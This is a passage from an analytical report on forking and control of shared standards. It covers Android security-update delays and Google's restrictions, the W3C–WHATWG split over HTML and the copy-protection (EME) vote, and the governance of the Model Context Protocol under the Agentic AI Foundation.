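| Google | 20 | Monthly updates | Three years promised | None |

Samsung's average delay is misleading because it includes a few devices with delays of several years. Samsung apparently assigned old patch dates to these devices in batches long afterwards. For 211 of the 256 Samsung devices with usable data, the average delay was under 70 days. Xiaomi had the shortest delay of the three outside manufacturers, but its phones got few updates and soon stopped getting any, so delay alone is a poor guide for buyers.

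The number of versions explains part of the difference. Acar and colleagues estimate that Samsung must prepare about 20,000 variations of each update for its models, countries and mobile networks. At the time of their study, Google supported 10 phones and Samsung supported 158. This extra work comes from variety within the approved family, which the ban on incompatible forks did not restrict.

The Xiaomi data also allow a rough comparison between phones with and without Google's services. Xiaomi supported its devices for China, which lack those services, for an average of 274 days, compared with 170 for the company overall. This gives no sign that phones without Google's services were less well maintained. But China is Xiaomi's home market and its engineers build all the versions together, so an independent fork might do worse. Nobody seems to have measured incompatible forks in the same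 way.

Some manufacturers also told users that their phones were up to date when important security fixes were missing. ITPro's *Android phone makers allegedly lied about missed security patches* describes a two-year study by the German firm SRLabs, which found this by examining the firmware, the built-in software, of 1,200 phones. Even a careful buyer could not check the date of a phone's last fixes and had to trust the manufacturer.

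Firmware released in 2019 missed about half as many fixes as comparable firmware from 2018, according to SRLabs figures reported by SecurityWeek. Major manufacturers released 90% of their different firmware builds within 38 days of Google's fixes. SRLabs (2020) blamed the remaining gap on the number of Android versions that each manufacturer had to support, and noted that the fastest manufacturers had released fewer devices.

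*Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates* (Deng, Acar and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier work to about 567,000 records covering 904 devices and six manufacturers, with data up to 2024. The timing of updates still varied notably by manufacturer, region and type of device.

Old phones are a larger problem than slow updates to new ones. In February 2026 about 42% of active Android devices ran Android 12 or older, which no longer gets security updates from Google, according to ARY News' *42% of Android phones now vulnerable to malware, report warns* (2026). These phones passed Google's compatibility tests when they were new. Acar and colleagues estimate that a phone accumulates an average of 382 known flaws in its first two years without updates, about 50 of them critical. They matched published flaws to each phone's Android version and chip, so some may not be exploitable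 on a particular phone.

### Treble, Mainline and the duty to update

Google's engineers attributed the delays mostly to incentives. Yim, Malchev and colleagues (2019), in *TREBLE*, rated Google's desire to update existing phones as high, phone makers' as medium and chip makers' as low. Chip makers adapted each Android version to their chips and phone makers then changed the result, so both routinely forked the code. When a new version came out, phone makers often had to wait for chip makers, which earned their money from new chips and had little interest in old ones.

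Treble, a redesign that Google built between 2016 and 2018, put the general part of Android in one package and the code for a particular chip or device in another, with fixed and tested interfaces between them. A phone maker could then update the general part without changing the chip maker's package. This made updates less expensive, and so reduced the amount a phone maker saves by neglecting them (s in the inequality). Treble also moved about 20 hardware components out of a highly privileged part of the system, so that an attacker who took over one of them gained less.

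*Deploying Android Security Updates*, by Jones, Yen and colleagues, measured Treble's effect on update delays in the United States. It used 1,953 update announcements from the four largest mobile networks between August 2015 and December 2019, covering 274 models from 25 manufacturers. Manufacturers and networks together took a median of 24 days to release a fix, and users took another 11 days to install it. Updates for phones with Treble came out seven days earlier on average than for phones without it, but they still took 19 days. Treble phones were newer, which might account for some of the gain, though the study found that delays generally changed little with a phone's age.

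Mainline, which Google introduced with Android 10, lets it send fixes for some system components directly to phones through Play services, without going through manufacturers. It had grown to 25 components by the time Acar and colleagues did their study. A fork without Play services can't get fixes this way and depends on its own developers to deliver them. Mainline therefore makes certified phones safer and gives users another reason to avoid forks.

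Google also began to use its contracts to require security updates. *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)* dates a 90-day update requirement to 2018, both in Google's general agreements with manufacturers and in a certification scheme for business phones. A manufacturer that neglected updates now risked losing its Play Store licence, so the contracts now protected security that users couldn't see for themselves.

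Xiaomi's average delay fell from 163 days for the fixes of December 2018 to 25 days for those of 2023. Treble, the new contract terms and bad publicity about missing fixes all arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to say which contributed most. Microsoft looked at the 100 most common models in its service for managing companies' phones and found that most had an update available in the same month as Google's bulletin or the next. Companies tend to buy models with good support, though, so updates for other phones may take longer.

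### Google's own delay in fixing Linux flaws

Even Google's good record depends on where a fix originates. Android's kernel, the core of the operating system, comes from Linux, so fixes made by Linux developers must pass through Google's versions to reach a phone. Farhang (2019), in *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?*, examined 2,470 patched flaws and found significant delays for those that came from Linux or affected Qualcomm's chips, although fixes already existed. *An Empirical Study of Android Security Bulletins in Different Vendors* (2020) covers 3,171 flaws and reports that delays were unlikely for flaws fixed in Android's own code.

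The Linux problem was still serious in 2026. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) traced fixes for 17 Linux flaws that they had shown to be exploitable on Android. Fixes took a median of 21.5 days to reach Google's kernel branches, based on 201 pairs of a flaw and a branch, and 181 days to reach the firmware of Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones. The second median is based on only eight pairs of a flaw and a phone, and another nine pairs were still unfixed when the study ended.

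In one case, Google had a fixed kernel branch ready on 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 still ran an older, unfixed one on 15 September, after three firmware releases. Google's bulletins listed only 3 of the 17 flaws. A phone can therefore install every monthly update on time, as Pixels did in Acar and colleagues' data, and still lack fixes that have been public for months.

Like the teams behind OpenSSL and its forks, Google has trouble carrying fixes from one version of shared code to another. No phone maker or chip maker outside Google caused the delay in getting fixes to Pixels, and stricter compatibility terms would not have shortened it.

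### Later source code and new limits on apps

Since 2025 Google has made Android harder to fork, without forbidding forks. In March 2025 it began developing all of Android in private, having previously developed some parts in public. With Android 16, in June 2025, it stopped publishing the device-specific files that volunteers had used to adapt Android to Pixel phones. In 2026 it went from publishing new source code roughly every quarter to twice a year.

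Developers of independent versions complained that they would have to work out for themselves what Google used to provide. Google replied that a single private version was simpler to maintain and that the open source project would continue. It also promised to keep publishing security fixes every month. The licence has not changed, but developers of forks now wait longer for new features.

From July 2025 Google also concentrated on the most dangerous flaws in its monthly security bulletins and left most other fixes for larger quarterly ones, which manufacturers could manage more easily. GrapheneOS objected that manufacturers would hold some fixes for months before the public got them. An attacker who obtained a leaked copy could use it to find the flaw on phones that were not yet fixed. The objection is serious because thousands of people at many companies have access to the fixes.

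In August 2025 Google separately announced that certified Android phones would accept apps, including those from outside the Play Store, only from developers who had confirmed their identity. The rule would start in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google argued that criminals whose apps it blocked could return under another name, and reported finding over 50 times more malware from internet sources than in the Play Store.

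F-Droid, a catalogue of free and open source apps, warned that the rule would end its service in its present form, because it cannot make volunteer developers register with Google. Critics also pointed out that an identity check does not examine the app itself. In November 2025 Google promised simpler accounts for students and hobbyists, and a way for experienced users to accept the risk and install unverified apps. This is the clearest concession in the case, and complaints were enough to win it without a credible fork.

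The EU has started to open parts of Android that a fork can't copy. BTW Media reports that a decision of 16 July 2026 requires Google to give rival AI assistants access to 11 Android functions on terms comparable to those its own assistant, Gemini, gets. Google has to make most of the changes by August 2027.

### Safety, market power or both

Different parts of Google's control over Android improved safety and increased its market power. Treble, Mainline and the update requirement probably made phones safer, though the size of each effect is uncertain. Google could introduce them because manufacturers wanted its apps, and it didn't need to restrict phones without those apps to do so. The ban on incompatible forks mainly gave Google market power. Google's internal documents, as cited in the court case, show that it designed the ban partly to deprive such forks of a market. Compatible phones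 still went without fixes for years while the ban was in force.

The best argument for the ban is that incompatible forks might have been even worse. Android could have splintered into many small forks, each with a few million users and little money, leaving app developers with more work and nobody responsible for old phones. But the ban covered careful forks as well as careless ones, so a phone maker bound by it could not have sold a stricter version of Android that failed one of Google's compatibility tests.

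The possibility of forking seems to have worried Google without making it give up much control. The Commission found that forks were a credible competitive threat, and Google responded by restricting them through contracts and keeping important functions out of the open code. Its payments to manufacturers may have been a concession to companies that could otherwise have left, but the payments gave users no say in Android's rules. Google relaxed its contractual ban on forks only after the Commission ordered it to.

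## Two standards bodies for HTML, 2004 to 2019

Two rival organisations maintained HTML, the language that describes the contents of a web page, for much of the period from 2004 to 2019. The first was the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a membership body that the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, founded in 1994. Several browser makers started the second, WHATWG, when they lost patience with the W3C, and they ended up controlling the standard's text. The two sides argued for years about whether a standard's licence should allow forks, but the licence had little influence on the outcome.

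### The browser wars

The Netscape Navigator browser came out in 1994 and took an early lead. Microsoft released Internet Explorer in August 1995 and began bundling it with Windows the following year. Internet Explorer's share of use rose from about 3% in 1996 to over 30% in 1998, according to Simcoe and Watson, and reached about 90% by the early 2000s.

Both companies added features that the other's browser could not display. Many developers built their sites for one browser and put up a logo such as "Best Viewed With Netscape Navigator". Others wrote two versions of each page, which meant more work for them, busier servers and slower downloads.

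Simcoe and Watson class this as a contested fork, in which Netscape relied on open standards and Microsoft tried to move away from them. Bill Gates had outlined Microsoft's strategy in a 1995 memo. The company would look for extra features that gave it an advantage with Windows customers and try to make its own document format the usual way to share rich documents online. Web pages that worked equally well everywhere would have given people less reason to buy Windows.

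The W3C responded by publishing common specifications for HTML and for CSS, which controls how a page looks. The Web Standards Project, a campaign founded in 1998, published "acid tests" that showed whether a browser followed the main standards. Simcoe and Watson credit both groups with helping to prevent a lasting split. But the tests put pressure on browser makers only by embarrassing them. A browser that failed one kept all its users, and Microsoft, with 90% of the market, could keep failing them for years.

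### The browser makers leave the W3C

By then the W3C considered HTML finished at version 4 and was developing a replacement, XHTML 2. A List Apart explains that XHTML 2 was not compatible with existing pages or earlier versions of HTML. A browser maker would have had to keep all its old code for the existing web and write new code for a language nobody had yet used to publish anything.

Opera, Apple and Mozilla wanted to extend HTML instead, so that developers could build whole applications with it. The browser developer Henri Sivonen (2011) recalled that the W3C's members voted against this work in June 2004. The dissenters formed WHATWG and did the work there.

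Their browsers had a small share of the market, so they could not impose a new HTML on the web the way Apple later imposed shorter certificate lifetimes. But the W3C could not make anyone implement XHTML 2 either. Ian Hickson, WHATWG's long-time editor, describes what happened to XForms, another W3C specification of the period (Hickson 2014). Its working group had agreed unanimously on the design, partly because the browser makers who disagreed had left, and no browser maker supported the result.

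In 2007 the W3C set up a new HTML group, which used WHATWG's text as the basis for HTML5, and in 2009 the W3C ended work on XHTML 2. No law or court forced the W3C to give up its own plan, so this is one of the clearest cases of a fork changing a steward's mind. The fork worked because the people who left wrote the browsers.

### Two texts drift apart

For a few years Hickson edited the specification for both bodies. In July 2012 he announced that the work would split, in a message that Carvalho later quoted on a W3C mailing list. The W3C's version got a different editor, and Hickson's team copied every open bug report so that each body had its own set.

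WHATWG maintained a "Living Standard" that its editors corrected continuously, while the W3C wanted fixed versions. The W3C generally added a feature to HTML5 only if at least two browsers had implemented it and tests showed that the implementations agreed. W3C (2013) acknowledged that HTML5 could therefore contain bugs that WHATWG had already fixed.

Many of the deliberate differences concerned accessibility. Like safety rules, accessibility rules cost the people who follow them some effort and mainly protect others, such as blind people who use screen readers. Three examples come from the W3C's own list of differences and from TPGi's *HTML5 Accessibility Chops*, an article by Steve Faulkner, who edited HTML for the W3C:

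- **The main element.** This marks the main content of a page, so that a screen reader can jump to it. The W3C allowed one visible main element per page, while WHATWG allowed any number.
- **Headings.** WHATWG had a method, the outline algorithm, for working out a heading's importance from its position in nested sections. Browsers did not implement it, so a page that relied on it could give screen reader users a misleading structure. The W3C told authors to number their headings correctly instead.
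- **Images in email.** WHATWG let the authors of HTML emails leave out the text that describes an image to someone who can't see it. The W3C did not.

The W3C was stricter in all three cases but more lenient in others. It let authors use tables for page layout if they labelled them properly, and it accepted a person's name as a citation.

Browser developers had to know which text to follow. In *W3C forks HTML yet again*, van Kesteren (2016) warned them against using the W3C's copy because WHATWG was working on important corrections, such as to the settings a browser uses when it requests an image. Anyone who worked from the copy could implement a known mistake. In *Thoughts on HTML5 Becoming a W3C Recommendation*, Sivonen advised browser developers not to read old snapshots at all.

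Proposals also had to be discussed in both bodies. *Operation convergence* (2013) follows a suggestion for a new "defer" attribute. The W3C's editors decided it was too late to add it to HTML5 and postponed it. WHATWG's contributors debated it at length, decided they needed browser makers' opinion, and were still waiting for it.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of engineers' time this took, and the critics may have exaggerated it. Nevile (2018), a message from a co-chair of the W3C's group, calls the differences "pretty small" and says that some were deliberate and others were bugs. Browser makers could also easily avoid most of the trouble by ignoring one of the texts. Lawson, in *On HTML5 vs Living Standard, W3C vs WHATWG*, reported in 2014 that Opera implemented from WHATWG's version, and Faulkner, in a comment on the same page, quoted a Mozilla engineer who also preferred it. Faulkner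 added that the popular checking tools for web authors followed the W3C's version, and that browser makers generally used the W3C's text for accessibility. A page with two visible main elements could therefore satisfy WHATWG's rules but fail those tools' checks.

The split was close to fragmentation, since both bodies said a single text would be better but each preferred its own. Browsers stayed largely compatible, so the split did less damage than the browser wars had.

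The W3C's version of HTML had some influence on WHATWG's. Faulkner began editing at the W3C partly because WHATWG had no element for a page's main content. WHATWG later added one, and its current standard has the W3C's limit of one visible main element per page. WHATWG removed the outline algorithm in 2022, three years after the W3C stopped writing a competing text. These changes came from good arguments and from how browsers behaved, so they are weak evidence that WHATWG feared losing control.

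### The W3C gives up its text

The W3C's working group members promised not to charge royalties on patents needed to implement its standards, and until 2017 this gave the W3C an advantage that WHATWG's supporters could not easily dismiss. According to TPGi's *Thoughts on “Notes from the future of HTML session at TPAC”*, it was the only reason anyone at that session had given for keeping a separate W3C version of HTML.

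In late 2017 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla gave WHATWG a patent policy and a formal structure, which they announced in WHATWG's *Further working mode changes*. All four main browser makers were now committed to WHATWG, whereas previously only some had taken part.

The W3C tried once more in 2018 with version 4.1 of the DOM, the interface through which scripts read and change a page. Lifehacker Australia reported that all four browser makers formally objected to this version, which the W3C had forked from WHATWG's text. A year later the W3C agreed to stop, saying in its announcement that two competing specifications were "generally harmful for the community".

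The agreement of 28 May 2019 leaves the development of HTML and the DOM mainly to WHATWG (W3C, 2019). The W3C cancelled HTML 5.3 and DOM 4.1. It can propose changes like anyone else, and can endorse a dated copy of WHATWG's text as its own recommendation. The agreement also sets out steps for handling objections from the W3C's group, from explaining the problem to WHATWG's editors up to a decision by the W3C's director.

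As a last resort, the W3C may still fork the standard by publishing a version with differences, but WHATWG may then end the agreement, and the W3C would lose its role in the main text. Either side can also leave with nine months' notice, and most of the terms are not legally binding.

### The quarrel over the licence

The W3C's standard licence used to forbid publishing modified versions of its specifications, so when WHATWG's founders left in 2004, they had to write their HTML specification from scratch. They put it under a permissive licence so that the next group of dissenters would not have to do the same.

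This put the W3C in the awkward position of building HTML5 from a text that anyone could fork while not letting anyone fork the result. Hickson accused the W3C of plagiarism for publishing copies under other editors' names. He also argued that having the right to fork the text was not a reason to do it. In his view, WHATWG's licence was meant for people who wanted to reuse the text in software and tutorials, and for successors in case WHATWG became a bad steward, not for a rival with a competing copy.

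The lawyer Luis Villa made the best case for a permissive licence in *Forking and Standards*. Volunteers and rival companies will put years of work into a shared text only if they trust whoever controls it. Many people working on HTML did not trust the W3C, which they blamed for holding up HTML from 1999 to 2006. Whoever controls a text can promise to look after it well by licensing it to allow forks, for the reason Fogel gave about open source projects. Villa thought the realistic alternative to a forkable W3C text might be no W3C text at all.

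Berjon argued in *W3C Specifications Should Use an Open License* that because forking takes a lot of work, a serious threat to fork shows that something is wrong with the standard, and that banning forks hides the problem until it gets worse. He expected few forks to last, partly because they lose the W3C's patent promises and partly because each additional fork is worth less. He admitted that forks could hurt people who depend on accessibility tools, which are often slow and expensive to update.

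In a 2009 poll, about 80% of the W3C members who took part opposed a licence that allowed forks. The W3C's chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, explained that members were happy with forks during early development, but thought that a finished standard would lose "status" if anyone could fork it (reproduced in van Kesteren, 2012, *Response from Jeff Jaffe on copyright*).

W3C's *FAQ Supplement Regarding License for HTML 5 Specifications* (2010) lists the other objections. It says that several versions would confuse web authors, who would have to learn them all, and that copyright, though imperfect, might discourage powerful governments or industries from making their own. The same document undermines the second argument by listing bodies that had already produced variants of W3C standards without permission, including the International Organization for Standardization. Berjon, who knew of several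 attempts to fork W3C specifications, wrote that the licence had not helped in any of them.

As a compromise, the W3C offered the HTML group three licences that would have allowed many kinds of fork but not those that led to incompatible standards. The group rejected all three. After a formal objection from Mozilla, W3C's *Proposed Permissive Copyright Experiment in HTML Working Group* (2013) suggested letting the group publish extensions to HTML under a Creative Commons licence that permits changes if the source is credited. Later notes by the W3C's Advisory Board record "no bad results" from the experiment.

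W3C's *Software and Document license* (2015), which working groups could choose for their specifications, allowed anyone to copy, modify and distribute a work for any purpose. W3C also kept its older general licence, and loosened it only for uses such as putting extracts in software or manuals. Anyone may fork HTML itself, because WHATWG's text is under a Creative Commons licence that permits it.

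The many confusing forks that had been feared did not follow. That supports Berjon, but it only modestly supports Villa's idea that the licence keeps a steward honest. The restrictive licence had not prevented the fork of 2004, and the permissive one did not help the W3C's fork of WHATWG's text succeed. A licence determines how much rewriting a fork requires, but it does not make browser makers adopt the fork.

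WHATWG could also dismiss developers' proposals, even though anyone could fork its text. When a group of web developers proposed the picture element, which lets a page offer different images to different screens, WHATWG at first preferred a vague alternative that it had put together in a few days. The developers' design was eventually accepted, which A List Apart credits to their persistence.

### Copy protection in the browser

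Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) provide a harder test of whether forking protects a standard from capture. EME is a W3C specification that lets a web page play copy-protected video by communicating with a decryption component in the browser, which unlocks the video if the user has a valid licence. EME standardises this communication but leaves the component's design to its maker, which usually keeps the code secret.

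Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved In Secret Vote* (2017) reports that the American film industry's association insisted on copy protection in HTML and that Netflix strongly supported it. Berners-Lee approved EME in July 2017. He considered it better for users' security, privacy and accessibility than the alternatives outside the web platform (InfoQ, 2017). His argument was reasonable, because film companies would not have released their films without copy protection, so without EME viewers would have had to install separate plug-ins or apps.

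The main safety objection was that the maker of a decryption component could sue researchers who looked for security flaws in it, because American copyright law makes it illegal to bypass copy protection. If researchers stayed away, flaws would remain in browsers that hundreds of millions of people use, including people who never watch a protected film.

EFF, then a W3C member, accepted that it could not stop EME and proposed a covenant in which participating companies would promise not to use that part of the law against security researchers. The W3C already required a similar promise about patents. Another member, the Center for Democracy and Technology, later suggested a much narrower version covering only researchers who revealed leaks of private data. Neither version won enough support.

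Opposition to EME was broad. According to EFF, the members who voted against publishing it without such protections included the German National Library, the UK's Royal National Institute of Blind People and the browser maker Brave. Pitts (2017) published the Ethereum Foundation's objection in *Statement Objecting To EME as a W3C Recommendation*. The foundation's own staff do security research.

W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* says that the W3C had tried several times to get agreement on a covenant and failed. It only recommended that companies not use the law against researchers. EFF appealed, objecting in its notice of appeal that the W3C had never put the covenant to its members. More than 5% of members asked for a vote on the decision, enough to trigger one (Mercier, 2017). In September, 58.4% voted to go ahead (ePanorama, *World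 Wide Web Consortium abandons consensus, standardizes DRM with 58.4% support*). The W3C published EME, and EFF resigned.

If EFF had forked the specification and added the covenant, the promise would have bound only the companies that signed it, and those most likely to sue had no reason to sign. A browser that refused to support EME without the covenant could not have played Netflix films, and most of its users would have blamed the browser. In the inequality from the first section, m worked against the stricter version. The large browsers already supported EME by 2017, so the fork would have started with almost no users.

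EME's supporters, by contrast, could have left quite easily. If the W3C had made the covenant compulsory, the browser makers and film companies could have published much the same specification somewhere else, as WHATWG's founders had done in 2004. That possibility probably weakened the W3C's position and helped the side that wanted fewer obligations, though the W3C could at least have withheld its endorsement by refusing to publish EME.

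EFF's resignation also fits Hirschman's warning that the members who care most are often the first to leave, because the W3C lost the covenant's most persistent advocate. The harm from not having the covenant is hard to estimate, since research that people avoid for fear of a lawsuit leaves no record.

### Who controls HTML now

The W3C now says that WHATWG's text is the current HTML standard and replaces all earlier ones. Under WHATWG's rules, only an editor may change that text, and a steering group above the editors has the "final say in all matters". WHATWG's *Steering Group Agreement* (2017) limits the group's membership to organisations that develop and widely distribute one of the core browser engines, the parts of browsers that turn HTML into visible pages. New members need the unanimous consent of the existing ones.

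Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla founded the steering group, and they were still its only members in March 2026, according to WHATWG's list. Most contested decisions need two thirds of the votes, which means three of the four members. Google can't change the rules alone, and any two members can block a decision. Website owners, disabled users and security researchers can comment and object, but have no vote.

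The voting rules make control look more evenly spread than it is. Microsoft gave up its own engine after the agreement and rebuilt its browser on Chromium, the open source code behind Google's Chrome. Opera, which helped found WHATWG, had switched to Chromium in 2013 and has no seat. Browsers based on Chromium account for roughly three quarters of web use in 2026, though counts vary with the method. Apple's engine, WebKit, has most of the rest, and Mozilla's has a few per cent.

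Google can therefore release a feature to most of the web's users before the other members agree to it, and developers may start to rely on it. Sites built for Chrome would then repeat the problem of the browser wars, with Google in Microsoft's position. Apple is the strongest check on Google because of its iPhone users, who also gave it influence over certificate lifetimes. Apple's influence comes partly from its requirement that every iPhone browser use WebKit, which applied everywhere for years and still applies in most countries.

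Anyone can fork Chromium as well as the HTML specification, and Microsoft, Opera and Brave all offer browsers built on Chromium. They can remove Google's services or add privacy features without breaking any websites. Changing how the engine treats HTML is much harder, because they have to keep each change working through Google's frequent updates and developers test their sites mainly in Chrome. Nevile warned in 2018, before Microsoft switched to Chromium, that a monoculture had "scary implications too". HTML now has one specification, which most programmers wanted, but fewer independent teams can disagree with it.

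## The Model Context Protocol and the foundation that governs it

The W3C and WHATWG published competing versions of HTML for years before one of them gave up. Rival AI companies agreed on the main standards for connecting AI agents much faster, adopting each other's designs and putting them under one foundation between November 2024 and August 2026. Anyone may still fork these standards, but nobody has done so on a significant scale. Agreement on one protocol did not make the connections secure, and it left control with a small group of companies.

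### How an agent uses a tool

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out using other software. To arrange a trip, it might search for flights, read the user's calendar and pay an airline. The model only produces text, so an ordinary program has to turn its requests into actions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is a specification for those requests and the replies to them.

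An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a search of a company's files. An MCP client is the part of an AI application, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that connects to servers. Some servers run on the user's computer and others on the internet.

Suppose a zoo makes its records available through an MCP server, and a keeper asks an agent what they contain about otters.

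1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server answers that it has one called "search" and describes the input that the tool needs.
2. The application gives the model this description along with the keeper's question, and the model decides to search for "otters".
3. The client sends the server a message. This is a shortened version of an example in the July 2026 release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026):

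```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search", "arguments": {"q": "otters"}}}
```

4. The server runs the search and returns the results, and the model uses them to write its answer.

A tool can also pause for the user's approval. The server replies that it needs more input, the application asks the user, and the client sends the tool call again with the user's answer. The database company Supabase wants to use this to check with users before an agent deletes data.

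Without a shared protocol, every application needs its own connector for every tool, so ten applications and 100 tools would need 1,000 connectors. With MCP, each application and each tool implements the protocol once, for a total of 110 implementations. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP as a response to this problem. The saving is a large coordination benefit in the sense of Simcoe and Watson's game, and it grows with every company that joins.

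### Rivals adopt the same protocols

OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025, although SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) describes Anthropic as OpenAI's best-funded startup rival. By December, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot also supported the protocol, and developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025).

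MCP connects agents to tools, while IBM and Google each designed a protocol that lets agents pass work to one another. IBM launched its Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) in March 2025, and Google followed in April with Agent2Agent (A2A). Under A2A, an agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, which other agents use to delegate tasks to it. IBM soon gave ACP to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts many shared software projects. Google moved A2A there in June (Linux Foundation, 2025).

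That August, IBM began winding down ACP and moved its work into A2A. In *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*, Blair and Segal (2025) promised guides to help ACP's users switch. Blair, who had led ACP at IBM, joined A2A's steering committee.

ACP and A2A could have led to fragmentation, in Simcoe and Watson's sense. But ACP was only about five months old, so IBM probably had little to lose by giving it up, and IBM got a say in A2A in return.

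MCP and A2A do different jobs, so neither had to displace the other. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant manager's agent that gets quotes from suppliers' agents through A2A and reads the restaurant's stock records through MCP. Two more protocols, UCP and AP2, handle the checkout and the payment.

On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation created the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic donated MCP, OpenAI donated AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block donated goose, a program for running agents. Xiong and colleagues write that the foundation was set up to stop the field from splitting into incompatible company systems. A2A joined on 17 August 2026. Google's Rao Surapaneni told Axios that customers were using agents from several suppliers and that those agents had to work together.

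The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) added four more projects on 22 October, which brought the total to ten:

- **Agent Skills**, from Anthropic, packages instructions and scripts that an agent can load when it needs them.
- **Open Responses**, from OpenAI, gives applications one format for sending requests to different companies' models.
- **OpenEnv**, from Hugging Face, provides a common framework for the practice environments in which developers train agents.
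- **OpenSandbox**, from Alibaba, runs agents' code in isolation from the rest of a computer.

Rivals had adopted some of these before the donation. Antipov (2026) reports in *Разработчики ликуют, юристы плачут* that, according to Anthropic, more than 70 platforms, including ChatGPT, support Agent Skills.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of MCP's programming toolkits at more than 400 million a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so this shows rapid growth but not the number of users. More than 150 organisations supported A2A by April, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Support can mean very little, but some companies rely on the protocol. Huawei, for instance, uses it to connect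 its phone assistant with agents inside other companies' apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

### Who decides what goes into MCP

In October 2026, Bucknall and colleagues published a study of the charters and rules that govern MCP. Two lead maintainers have ultimate authority over the protocol and hold their posts for life. Only they may propose changes to how it is governed. Below them, six core maintainers make the technical decisions. Anyone may contribute, but contributors cannot remove a leader. The top posts are filled by invitation, and everyone in them works for one of eight companies.

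The same eight companies dominate the foundation. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI hold "platinum" membership, the highest of four paid tiers. Each appoints one person to the technical committee and one to the governing board, which controls the budget and reviews new projects. The charter limits platinum membership to eight companies, and all eight places have been taken since the launch.

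For a three-year startup period, platinum members that have donated projects can also veto changes to the charter, new rules, a higher cap on platinum members and the admission of further projects. Bucknall and colleagues name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this power. If the other seven platinum members wanted to give smaller members a board seat, OpenAI alone could block the change.

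Other foundations within the Linux Foundation share out power more widely. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) looks after software for running programs across many servers, and the PyTorch Foundation looks after a popular toolkit for building AI models. Bucknall and colleagues compared how the three fill their governing boards:

| Who gets seats | Agentic AI Foundation | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
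|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum members | One each, with a cap of eight members | One each | One each |
| Gold members | One between them | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Silver members | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Others | None | Chairs of two technical bodies and two elected programmers | One associate member and one technical representative |

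The Agentic AI Foundation grew from 49 members at its launch to more than 300 by October 2026 (Smith, *AAIF Hits 10 Projects*, 2026). None of the newcomers could become a platinum member. Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo joined in the gold tier (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026), so they share one board seat with every other gold member.

The CNCF's charter also lists neutrality as a value and rejects "pay-to-play" decisions. The CNCF has a separate board for organisations that use its software but don't sell it. Contributors to Kubernetes, one of its projects, elect a seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. PyTorch's governance is closer to MCP's because it also has a lead maintainer with great personal authority. However, a large enough majority of PyTorch's core maintainers can remove the lead maintainer.

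The IETF, which publishes the TLS standard, has no members, and anyone may take part. Ten randomly chosen participants appoint most of its leaders, usually for two years. Twenty eligible participants can petition to remove a leader, which a second randomly chosen committee can do by a three-quarters majority. In practice the IETF is less open, since companies pay staff to take part full-time, and the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of its draft standards from 2010 to 2019.

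The Agentic AI Foundation disputes that any single company controls the outcome. Its technology chief, Manik Surtani, told Smith that work on the specifications would become more open and that regular contributors would have a real chance of becoming maintainers. That would bring more people into the work but would not change who makes the final decisions or holds the vetoes.

Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's leaders could use this power to favour their own employers' products, block features that would help competitors, or refuse a security measure that an employer disliked, though they don't accuse anyone of doing so. The rules make this kind of capture possible, and outsiders would have few ways to end it.

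### Could a fork of MCP succeed?

Bucknall and colleagues think a rival fork of MCP is "likely infeasible in practice", because MCP is so widespread and many of the companies that might pay for an alternative already support MCP through the foundation. They add that a right to fork is of little use to people who never write code for MCP but still have an interest in how it is run.

The earlier cases support this view as it applies to outsiders. Just as a fork of HTML needs support from browser makers, a fork of MCP would need support from the makers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, all of which are platinum members of the foundation that governs MCP.

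Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, by contrast, could publish their own version of MCP and build it into their products if they fell out with its maintainers, as the founders of WHATWG did with HTML in 2004. They would risk losing compatibility with existing servers, but they could bring many users with them. The possibility of a fork therefore strengthens companies that already have seats on the board and does little for small developers or security researchers.

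That possibility may have influenced Anthropic's decision to give MCP away. No law required the donation, but a protocol owned by one AI company always risked losing the support of that company's rivals. Anthropic's product chief, Mike Krieger, said in the foundation's launch announcement that the move would keep MCP "open, neutral, and community-driven". The concession was limited, though, because the lead maintainers kept their authority and Anthropic received a veto in the new foundation.

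A serious argument for keeping control in few hands is that a small team can keep the design coherent while MCP grows quickly, and can adopt a security feature without waiting for hundreds of companies to agree. Bucknall and colleagues accept that this might make MCP safer. They use a distinction from Fritz Scharpf, whose example of steel production appeared earlier, between rules that are legitimate because the people affected had a say and rules that are legitimate because the results serve those people. They do not judge whether MCP's results serve the people it affects.

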